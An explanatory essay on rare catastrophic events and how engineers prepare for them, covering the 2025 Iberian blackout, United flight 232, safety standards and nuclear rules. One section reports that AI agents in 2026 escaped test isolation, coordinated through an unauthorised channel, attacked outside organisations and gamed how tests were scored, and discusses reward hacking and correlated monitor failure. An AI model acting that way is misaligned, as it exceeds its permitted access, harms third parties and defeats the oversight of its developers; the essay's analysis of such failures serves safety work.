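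The strongest evidence that people knew of the problem comes from slides by EPRI (2025), an American electric power research institute. They chart how many hours the voltage in Spain had exceeded 420 kilovolts and how many plants had been disconnected by overvoltage protection, and they list a 2023 talk by a Red Eléctrica engineer as a source. For many years, Spain had required renewable plants to be able to control voltage, but it had not used that capability. Red Eléctrica planned to start using it in the last quarter of 2025, which began five months after the blackout.

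Other warnings are weaker. El Español's *No hay viento favorable para quien no sabe dónde va* (2026), an opinion piece by an engineer, cites an annual report that Red Eléctrica's parent company published two months before the blackout, which mentioned a greater risk of incidents affecting supply. Companies list many risks in such reports, and most never happen. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports a claim by the association of large electricity companies that Red Eléctrica ignored repeated voltage alerts and ran the grid on the day of the blackout with the least conventional generation of the year. The association's members own power stations that the panel also criticised, so it has an interest in blaming the operator. But EPRI supports part of the claim, reporting that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled for that day than for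 any other in 2025 and that nobody had replaced one that dropped out the night before.

Incident reporting rules can hide such warnings. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a post that reproduces part of the final report, notes that Spain's voltage was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds, but an excess counts as a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. If the grid had survived, the statistics would not have recorded the overvoltage itself as a violation.

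Albustami and Taha conclude that the path was close to a black swan, because nobody could have predicted how so many factors would combine minute by minute. They call the mechanism a "gray rhino", a probable and visible threat that people neglect until it strikes. The distinction is useful because engineers didn't need to predict the path. Absorbing more reactive power would have helped whichever plant disconnected first. High voltage was not only a danger in Spain, since an overvoltage also split part of North Macedonia's grid three weeks later, according to ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026).

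### Repairs to the grid

The panel recommended that renewable plants respond to the voltage instead of following a fixed power factor, that operators see in real time how much reactive power is available, and that all of Europe keep its main grids between 380 and 420 kilovolts. It also recommended better protection settings, defence plans that can handle fast voltage changes, and regular tests of restarting the grid. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) also lists standard rules for collecting data among the recommendations, because missing records had left some disconnections unexplained.

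Spain has made the most measurable progress on the first of these. Plants began to follow voltage instructions in real time on 17 March 2026. *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026) reports that Red Eléctrica had approved 15 of a possible 32.5 gigawatts for this by 30 October. At the recent pace of about 5 gigawatts every three months, approving the rest would take until late summer or autumn 2027.

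In the meantime, Red Eléctrica keeps more gas-fired power stations running as a constant safety margin, at a visible cost. Rinnovabili's *Spagna, congestioni di rete* reports that renewable plants have lost €140 million in revenue since the blackout because the grid could not take their output. The need to keep the grid stable accounted for about half of the output lost to technical limits in 2026.

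A forecast might allow a smaller margin. Albustami and Taha propose software that calculates whether each disturbance on a list would push other plants past their disconnection voltage. In a simulated grid with the weaknesses of Spain's, it flagged the fall in output that started the collapse. It also flagged 45 of 73 other disturbances, including every one that proved dangerous in a full simulation. But the software requires the voltage measured by each plant's protection. In four smaller test grids, when it had only measurements from the main grid, it lacked the data to assess 98% of the plants. It also cannot flag disturbances that are not on the list, and nobody has yet compared its results with measurements from a real grid.

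### An airliner without hydraulics

On 19 July 1989, United Airlines flight 232 was flying from Denver to Chicago when the fan disk of its tail engine broke apart. The aircraft, a DC-10, had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, and the crew lost all three. According to the 1990 accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had considered the loss of all three systems so unlikely that they saw no need for an emergency procedure.

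Such a belief looks reasonable if the three systems are assumed to fail independently, but the lines of all three ran through the tail, close enough for fragments of one engine to reach them. If each system failed independently on one flight in 1,000, all three would fail on one flight in a billion. There had also been warnings. In 1981, an engine failure disabled three of the four hydraulic systems on a Lockheed TriStar. In 1985, a Japan Airlines 747 lost all of its hydraulics when a bulkhead burst, and 520 people died. Flight 232 fits Aven's third kind of black swan, an event that those responsible knew of but judged negligible.

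The crew improvised by controlling the aircraft with the two engines under the wings. More thrust on the left engine swings the nose right. The left wing then moves faster and gains lift, so the aircraft banks into a right turn. More thrust on both engines makes the aircraft climb, and less makes it descend. Dennis Fitch, an instructor travelling as a passenger, came to the cockpit and worked the throttles.

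An aircraft flown this way keeps pitching slowly up and down. It dives and gains speed, the extra speed gives more lift, and it climbs until it slows and dives again. A simple approximation for the length of one cycle is

$$T \approx \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\pi v}{g},$$

where $v$ is the speed and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. At 215 knots, the speed at which flight 232 reached the runway, this is about 50 seconds. Engines take several seconds to respond, and the climb takes longer still, so the crew had to correct each dive before it became obvious.

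They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, after 44 minutes. In the last seconds, the nose and right wing dropped, and the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived. Local emergency services had held a large disaster drill in 1987, which helped even though nobody had planned for this failure. Pilots later tried the same landing in a simulator, and the Safety Board concluded that success depended too much on chance for airlines to teach the technique.

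The regulator then required the DC-10 to have a valve that closes when hydraulic fluid escapes, so that some control remains after similar damage. The valve is a cheap remedy for one way of losing hydraulics.

### Landing on thrust alone

A computer can correct the slow pitching much better than a pilot, because it measures small changes and adjusts both engines continuously. Frank Burcham and his colleagues at NASA built such a system and landed an F-15 with it in 1993. On 29 August 1995, an MD-11, the successor to the DC-10, became the first airliner to land this way. The pilot selected a direction and an angle of descent, and the computer controlled the engines.

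In their 1997 NASA report, Burcham and colleagues describe 25 hours of tests of the system on an MD-11, where it required only new software in existing computers. It made three landings without normal flight controls, some with no pilot input, and the team also tried it at altitude with all hydraulic systems switched off. These tests are strong evidence that the system could have brought flight 232 to a runway under control, but they don't prove that it would work with a damaged wing or only one engine.

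No manufacturer is known to have fitted it to a production airliner. The reasons are easier to infer than to document. Regulators did not require it, and an airline gains little from a system it will almost certainly never use. A calculation with invented figures shows the difficulty. Suppose that all hydraulics fail on one flight in 200 million, that an airliner makes 20,000 flights in its life, and that the system would then save 200 people. If each life counts as $10 million, the expected benefit is

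$$\frac{20{,}000}{200{,}000{,}000}\times 200\times \$10\text{ million}=\$200{,}000$$

per aircraft. For the 200 MD-11s that were ever built, this comes to $40 million, which would have to cover certification, maintenance and training, as well as the risk that the software took over by mistake. The same software on thousands of aircraft would be much easier to justify.

Manufacturers also reduced the risk by adding a backup to hydraulic power. The Airbus A380, for example, can also move its control surfaces with electric power, so pilots can still control it after losing all hydraulics, even if the engines can't provide the thrust that NASA's system needs. But older aircraft kept flying without either safeguard. In November 2003, a missile disabled the hydraulics of a DHL cargo aircraft over Baghdad. Its crew of three landed it by manually adjusting engine thrust, and all survived.

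### AI agents outside their tests

In 2026, several AI developers temporarily lost control of agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The largest known incident began at OpenAI during a test of agents' hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, alongside an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The later dates in this table come from the companies' announcements and from Axios, Anadolu Agency, Press Trust of India and Reuters.

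| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training; its largest planned run stays on hold until 28 August |
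| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent in training contacts an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stops the run |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools |
| 28 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra |

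OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim made it public. It had relied mainly on isolation, a permanent margin, and once that failed, it detected the attack too slowly to limit the damage. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It judged that most of this effort went into working out how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers.

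The pauses were improvised, but they didn't require finding the fault, just as keeping robotaxis in the depot doesn't. The incident of 20 September suggests that OpenAI's changes over the summer had not solved the problem, although this time OpenAI itself caught the agent. Press Trust of India links the broader pause to that incident, while the Associated Press links it to earlier ones in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

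Some evidence also suggests that newer models stray from their tasks more often. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's Astra before its release, in simulation and without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to The Next Web, Astra launched an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. Developers can measure behaviour this common directly in tests, without the tail forecasts they need for rare replies.

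In September, OpenAI also proposed that developers prepare a safety case before a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Developers have more often focused such checks on a model's release, but the agents in these incidents caused harm during testing and training. Preparing the case before training would make a reactive measure proactive. The value of doing so depends on who can reject the case, because a developer that judges its own case has a commercial reason to accept it.

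### Whether a warning rules out a black swan

Researchers had warned about such behaviour long before July. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described systems that exploit how their performance is scored. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that when a hacking test was broken, its o1 model used a fault in the test environment to get the answer another way.

Whether an event counts as a black swan depends less on whether anyone warned of it than on how the people responsible judged the warning, as in Aven's scheme. Someone has warned of nearly everything, so if any earlier warning disqualified an event, there would be almost no black swans. OpenAI tried to isolate its agents, so it evidently considered an escape possible. That makes the escape a grey swan, although the cooperation of hundreds of agents may have been a surprise. Spain's grid operator had likewise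 scheduled the remedy for its voltage problem, but too late. The manufacturer of the DC-10 had prepared nothing for the loss of all hydraulics, so flight 232 is the most plausible black swan of the three.

An operator that receives 100 plausible warnings a year, of which one comes true, can't halt everything for each warning, but it can look for measures that address many of them at once, such as spare reactive power or an alarm for any unexpected outside connection.

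### Many safeguards and one cause

Fault tolerance is a measure of this kind. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses how developers could argue that an advanced AI system is safe even though they can't rule out rare failures. It proposes making sure that a catastrophe would require many failures at once, which will almost never happen if the failures are independent.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which misbehaves on 1% of days, and its staff can handle up to 49 misbehaving agents a day. On an average day, about ten misbehave. If the agents fail independently, the chance of 50 or more misbehaving on the same day is less than one in a billion billion. This calculation doesn't depend on why an agent fails, so it also covers causes that nobody has imagined.

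Now suppose the agents all misbehave together on one day in 100 and behave well on the rest. Each agent still misbehaves on 1% of days, so tests of single agents would give the same result. But the catastrophe now has a 1% chance of happening each day, because this is a common-cause failure, like that of robotaxis in a blackout.

Copies of one model share its faults, and a message from one agent can change what the others do. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did not fail independently. A developer who relies on fault tolerance would therefore have to test agents in groups, limit the messages between them, and use monitors built on different models. Even then, the monitors may share training data or a data centre and so could fail together, as the three hydraulic systems on flight 232 did because their lines ran through the same few metres of the tail.

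## How often control research deals with extreme events, and why so seldom

The manufacturer of flight 232's aircraft made no preparations for the loss of all hydraulics because it thought that loss too unlikely. Some researchers say control engineering as a whole has a similar gap, with few strategies that deal explicitly with extreme events. This claim is hard to check because surveys of the field usually sort papers by other criteria.

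### Counting the papers

*Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) classifies 186 papers published since 2015 on systems that computers monitor and control, such as driverless cars, drones and power grids. The table shows how often the papers used some of the main strategies for handling uncertainty. A paper can appear in several rows.

| Strategy | Papers | Share of 186 |
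|---|---|---|
| Optimisation and resource management | 72 | 38.7% |
| Simulation and digital twins (simulations matched to a real machine) | 58 | 31.2% |
| Security and resistance to attack | 43 | 23.1% |
| Probabilistic modelling | 40 | 21.5% |
| Robust and adaptive control | 37 | 19.9% |
| Scenario-based testing | 35 | 18.8% |
| Formal verification | 34 | 18.3% |
| Adaptation during operation | 12 | 6.5% |
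| Fault tolerance, runtime assurance and Simplex designs | 10 | 5.4% |

None of the survey's strategies or its 16 types of uncertainty is specific to events that designers did not anticipate. The closest type is doubt about whether test scenarios cover rare or critical cases, which appears in 12 papers. The share that deals with extremes is about 5% if only fault-tolerant designs count, and 19% if scenario-based testing counts.

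Khan and colleagues also say they examined whether researchers consider uncertainty in normal operation or mainly in exceptional situations, such as failures and attacks. Counting the studies of each kind would come close to testing the claim that control research seldom deals with extreme events, but under the research question they name for this, they list mitigation strategies instead.

Their sample is also a poor guide to control research. They kept only papers from chosen venues, mostly in software engineering, and this filter and a limit on years removed 2,517 of the 2,726 records from their main database. Their list omits *Automatica* and *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, two leading control journals, whose papers could enter the sample only through citations. They also identified the types of uncertainty mainly from abstracts, so they could have missed extreme cases discussed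 only later in a paper.

Gutfraind's catalogue lists more than 110 strategies, 10 of them reactive, but it can't settle the question either, because he didn't sample systematically and counted each strategy once, however often engineers use it. The category counts add up to 119 because some strategies belong to several categories, and the figure of 10 depends on his choice to count early warning as reactive but not contingency planning. If anything, the catalogue is evidence against the claim, because he argues that many of its strategies, such as layered defences, help against unknown unknowns without a forecast.

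*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review closer to control engineering, defines a contingency as a "known unknown", an event whose form designers know but whose timing and likelihood they don't. This excludes events nobody imagined. Its table of representative work includes four papers on unrecognised hazards and other out-of-distribution inputs, among them those by Sinha and colleagues and by Ganai and colleagues. All four are listed as having probabilistic assurances but no formal guarantee, although the table lists many formal guarantees for physical hazards.

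Power engineers also tend to plan for a listed set of failures. *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (2026) describes one group of studies on scheduling power stations that fixes the possible outages in advance. These studies commonly use the "N − 1" rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one component. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 such cases, but 499,500 ways to lose two components and about 166 million ways to lose three. The review also covers studies that plan for hurricanes and extreme rain, so power research does deal with familiar kinds of extreme event.

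Other researchers design controllers specifically to stop extreme events. In *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* (2026), a controller predicts where rogue waves will form in a simulation, acts mainly there, and stops when it no longer predicts one. The claim that control research seldom deals with extreme events is therefore too broad if it includes grey swans. It is more plausible for black swans, although none of these reviews measures how often control papers consider them.

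A better estimate would come from drawing control papers at random and recording whether each one includes an extreme event in its design goal, its tests, or neither. If 5% of 400 papers included one in either place, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

### Averages and rare losses

One proposed reason for the neglect is that engineers often judge a controller by its average performance. Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025), in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, analyse this for mobile networks that use machine learning. Such a system chooses the settings $\theta$ that minimise the average loss

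$$R(\theta)=\int_\Omega L(\omega,\theta)\,\mathbb{P}(d\omega),$$

where $\omega$ is a situation, $L$ the loss in it and $\mathbb{P}$ the probability. If the situations that matter for a rare disaster have a total probability of $\varepsilon$, their contribution to the average approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ does. Training would then remove any emergency routine that costs more per run than the disaster adds to the average.

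Matthiesen and colleagues go further and state that the contribution shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ for any loss with a finite average. This is true if losses have an upper limit, but not in general. Suppose $\omega$ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the loss is $\omega^{-0.9}$, which is enormous when $\omega$ is close to zero. The average loss is 10. The worst one-in-a-million cases contribute

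$$\int_0^{10^{-6}}\omega^{-0.9}\,d\omega = 10\times(10^{-6})^{0.1}\approx 2.5,$$

or a quarter of the total. As AI Safety Book's *tail events and black swans* notes, rare events can dominate the expected impact when the distribution has a long tail. Averaging is therefore a weaker explanation for neglect than it seems, provided designers enter the true size of the losses.

A harder problem is that a learning system has to encounter the loss to learn from it. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given example has about a 90% chance of being absent from 100,000 independent training examples. Matthiesen and colleagues consider it futile to generate artificial examples of unknown unknowns, and conclude that the system would have to keep learning while operating.

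Instead of the plain average, engineers can minimise CVaR, the average over the worst cases, or penalise extreme events directly, as the fluid-control tasks in HydroGym do. Both still require the model or simulator to include the event.

### Guarantees that need a limit

Control theorists may also avoid extreme events because a proof needs a bounded disturbance set. Zheng and colleagues observe that formal guarantees typically assume bounded disturbances and exactly known equations, and that nobody can specify in advance how far an unfamiliar scene will differ from the training data. Researchers who want to publish a theorem therefore have an incentive to choose problems with known limits, although the review doesn't measure how many do so for this reason.

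A bound need not name the cause, however. Suppose a car can see only a distance $d$ past a parked lorry and can brake at a rate $b$. Ignoring reaction time, it can stop within the visible stretch if its speed is at most

$$v=\sqrt{2bd}.$$

With $b=6$ metres per second squared, the bound is about 68 kilometres an hour for a view of 30 metres and 39 for a view of 10. A car that stays within it can stop for a fallen tree or a sofa, even if nobody had listed sofas as a possible obstacle. But the bound assumes that the obstacle is stationary, that the sensors detect it and that the brakes work on the surface.

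### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 require

Safety certification traditionally starts from a list of hazards. Matthiesen and colleagues argue that a strategy based mainly on such a list is unlikely to work against unknown unknowns, but a list would still help some engineers. In *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), a survey of researchers who study software that adjusts itself, only 17 of 53 participants said they handled uncertainty systematically, and one wished for a checklist of things that can fail.

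Two standards for automated driving call for developers to look for hazards they have not already listed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that cars cause without any part breaking, for example when a camera mistakes a white lorry for sky. It divides driving scenarios into four groups.

| Scenario | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Known and harmless | Checks that the car handles it safely |
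| Known and hazardous | Improves the function or restricts its use until the risk is acceptable |
| Unknown and hazardous | Searches for such scenarios and gives evidence that the remaining risk is low enough |
| Unknown and harmless | May discover it during the search, but has no risk to reduce |

Developers can search for unknown hazards with random simulations, long test drives and analyses of what might confuse a sensor. They also set a validation target. If a company accepts one hazardous error per 10 million hours of driving, then by the rule of three it needs about 30 million hours without such an error to show with 95% confidence that the car meets the target. It would have to justify any simulated hours it counts. Once the car meets the target, the company can release it even if unknown hazards remain, so the standard also calls for monitoring after release to find hazards the tests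 missed.

As with any clean driving record, a hazard that didn't occur during the tests, such as an earthquake, hardly affects whether a system meets the target. ISO 21448 also leaves component faults to ISO 26262 and attacks to cybersecurity standards, so an event that combines a fault, an attack and a confusing scene would fall partly under all three.

UL 4600, first published by the American safety organisation UL in 2020, applies to autonomous products more broadly. Koopman led its drafting. It requires a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. The developer must address each topic on the standard's long lists or explain why it doesn't apply. The lists include topics that people may forget, such as maintenance, human behaviour and failures outside the vehicle. An independent assessor then checks the case.

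To deal with unknowns, UL 4600 relies on safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For example, a robotaxi company might claim that its assistants answer 99% of cars' questions within 30 seconds. If the assistants answer only 90% in that time during a small power cut, the company has to investigate, even though nobody was hurt. The investigation could expose a false assumption before a larger event does, but only if someone stated the assumption and chose to measure it.

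Neither standard sets a single threshold that proves a car safe, and both are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them. A company that follows either one must search for hazards missing from its list and keep searching after release, but its cars can still encounter a black swan.

### Accidents beyond the design basis

Nuclear regulators have gone further by requiring preparations for events more severe than a plant's design basis, the set of events it must withstand by design. The design basis plays much the same role as a controller's disturbance set. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, it included a tsunami of about 6 metres. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the plant and disabled most of its emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

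The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered nuclear plants to prepare for such events in 2012 and made the requirements permanent in 2019. Each plant must be able to keep its reactor core and spent fuel cool, and its containment intact, after losing all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water. Operators begin with installed equipment, then connect portable pumps and generators kept on site, then bring in equipment from outside. The industry maintains two depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, to supply any plant within 24 hours.

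The rule specifies which functions the plant loses, but not the exact cause. Portable pumps help after a flood, an earthquake or a storm, if they survive and workers can connect them. A list of essential functions is also much shorter than a list of everything that could disable them.

The size of the event still matters, because the same flood could destroy the portable pumps. The 2019 rule requires reasonable protection for this equipment only against natural events up to the size assumed in the plant's original design basis. A divided Commission had removed a draft requirement to use newly calculated hazards rather than the original ones. A plant could therefore comply with the rule and still lose its backup equipment to a flood larger than the old estimate, unless the regulator had required more protection at that plant.

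Power grids are another counterexample. A 2017 European regulation requires the operators of main grids to write defence plans to limit a spreading failure and restoration plans to restart the grid. North American operators have written restoration plans too. *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (2026) cites those of Ontario and of the operator in the American Midwest.

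Like the nuclear rule, defence plans respond to effects, whatever their cause. The automatic schemes in the European regulation address frequency that is too low or too high and voltage collapse, but in Spain in 2025 the voltage rose. Planning by effect avoids having to list every cause, but leaving out an effect can do as much harm as leaving out a cause.

### Too few tests

Researchers tend to work on problems where they can compare results. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) called for benchmarks with extreme events, including some that people find difficult, and for simulated worlds in which a random shock permanently changes what happens next. They noted that even enormous collections of driving data had not made cars reliable in unusual situations.

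Researchers have since built some of these tests. HydroGym, for example, gives them a shared test flow with sudden bursts. But in 2026 Zheng and colleagues were still calling for standard benchmarks for contingency planning, so cars still lack a standard test.

A benchmark can also lose its value once developers see it. If they train on its events, such as collapsed bridges and floating furniture, a high score shows that the car can handle those events, but not that it can handle new ones. The organisers would have to keep some events secret and replace them regularly. Even a secret test would contain only events the organisers had thought of, so these could be black swans for the developers but not for everyone.

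### Costs now, benefits later

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that companies have incentives to make systems partly robust, but usually not to prepare them for rare events outside past experience. Competitors press them to release products early and cheaply. For example, they say Boeing made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with its rival. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. They add that strong safety rules almost always follow a catastrophe.

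The timing of rewards makes this worse. *Managing Extraordinary Risks* (2018), by the risk-policy advisory body IRGC, observes that major events usually happen too rarely to influence the normal planning of businesses and governments. If a disaster strikes once in 50 years on average, a manager who stays for four years has only about an 8% chance of seeing it, so a successor probably gets the benefit of any preparation the manager pays for. *Taming the Swan*, a business book chapter, likewise describes resistance inside companies to costly preparations. The fate of NASA's thrust-only landing system fits this pattern.

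Events since 2021 mostly support the argument. San Francisco asked the state for emergency drills after robotaxis had blocked its streets, and OpenAI paused training after its agents had escaped their tests. Waymo suspended its service before a storm in November 2026, giving up fares, but its cars had stalled in another storm five days earlier. ISO 21448 and the later editions of UL 4600 have made it easier to demand preparation, but they are voluntary, so a competitor who ignores them still has an advantage.

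Regulators sometimes act before a catastrophe. In 1988, 23 years before the Fukushima accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required nuclear plants to be able to withstand a total loss of alternating-current power for a limited time, after studies had identified the danger. Such a rule was probably easier to impose on reactors than it would be on robots or software, because reactors have few owners and a powerful regulator.

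### Misjudging small probabilities

People may also neglect extreme events because they underestimate them. Jin and Lee say that people often underestimate the likelihood of rare events, citing the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, but Kahneman and Tversky found that people may either ignore a very small probability or give it too much weight. Later experiments suggest that people tend to give a rare outcome too much weight when someone describes the risk with numbers, and too little when they learn from their own experience, in which it has usually not happened.

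Engineers judge risk both from written analyses, which give them a number, and from years of uneventful operation, which lead them to expect that nothing will go wrong. Few people around the Indian Ocean had experienced a tsunami before the 2004 disaster, so they had little reason from experience to fear one. Misjudgement is therefore a more convincing explanation for the neglect of extreme events where people rely on a clean record than where they have calculated the risk.

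Even when engineers calculate how severe an event could be, their company may not prepare for it. In 2008, engineers at the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumptions behind the figure and asked for more study instead of building defences. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the managers misjudged the probability or were reluctant to pay, because a manager who wants to avoid the expense also has a reason to doubt the estimate.

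The terms "black swan" and "perfect storm" can make reluctance to deal with extreme events look reasonable. Claims Journal (2012), reporting on a paper by the Stanford engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, notes that people often use both terms to justify inaction until after the event. A perfect storm is a chance combination of rare but known events. An analyst can estimate the probability of such a combination from its parts, so the label doesn't justify failing to try.
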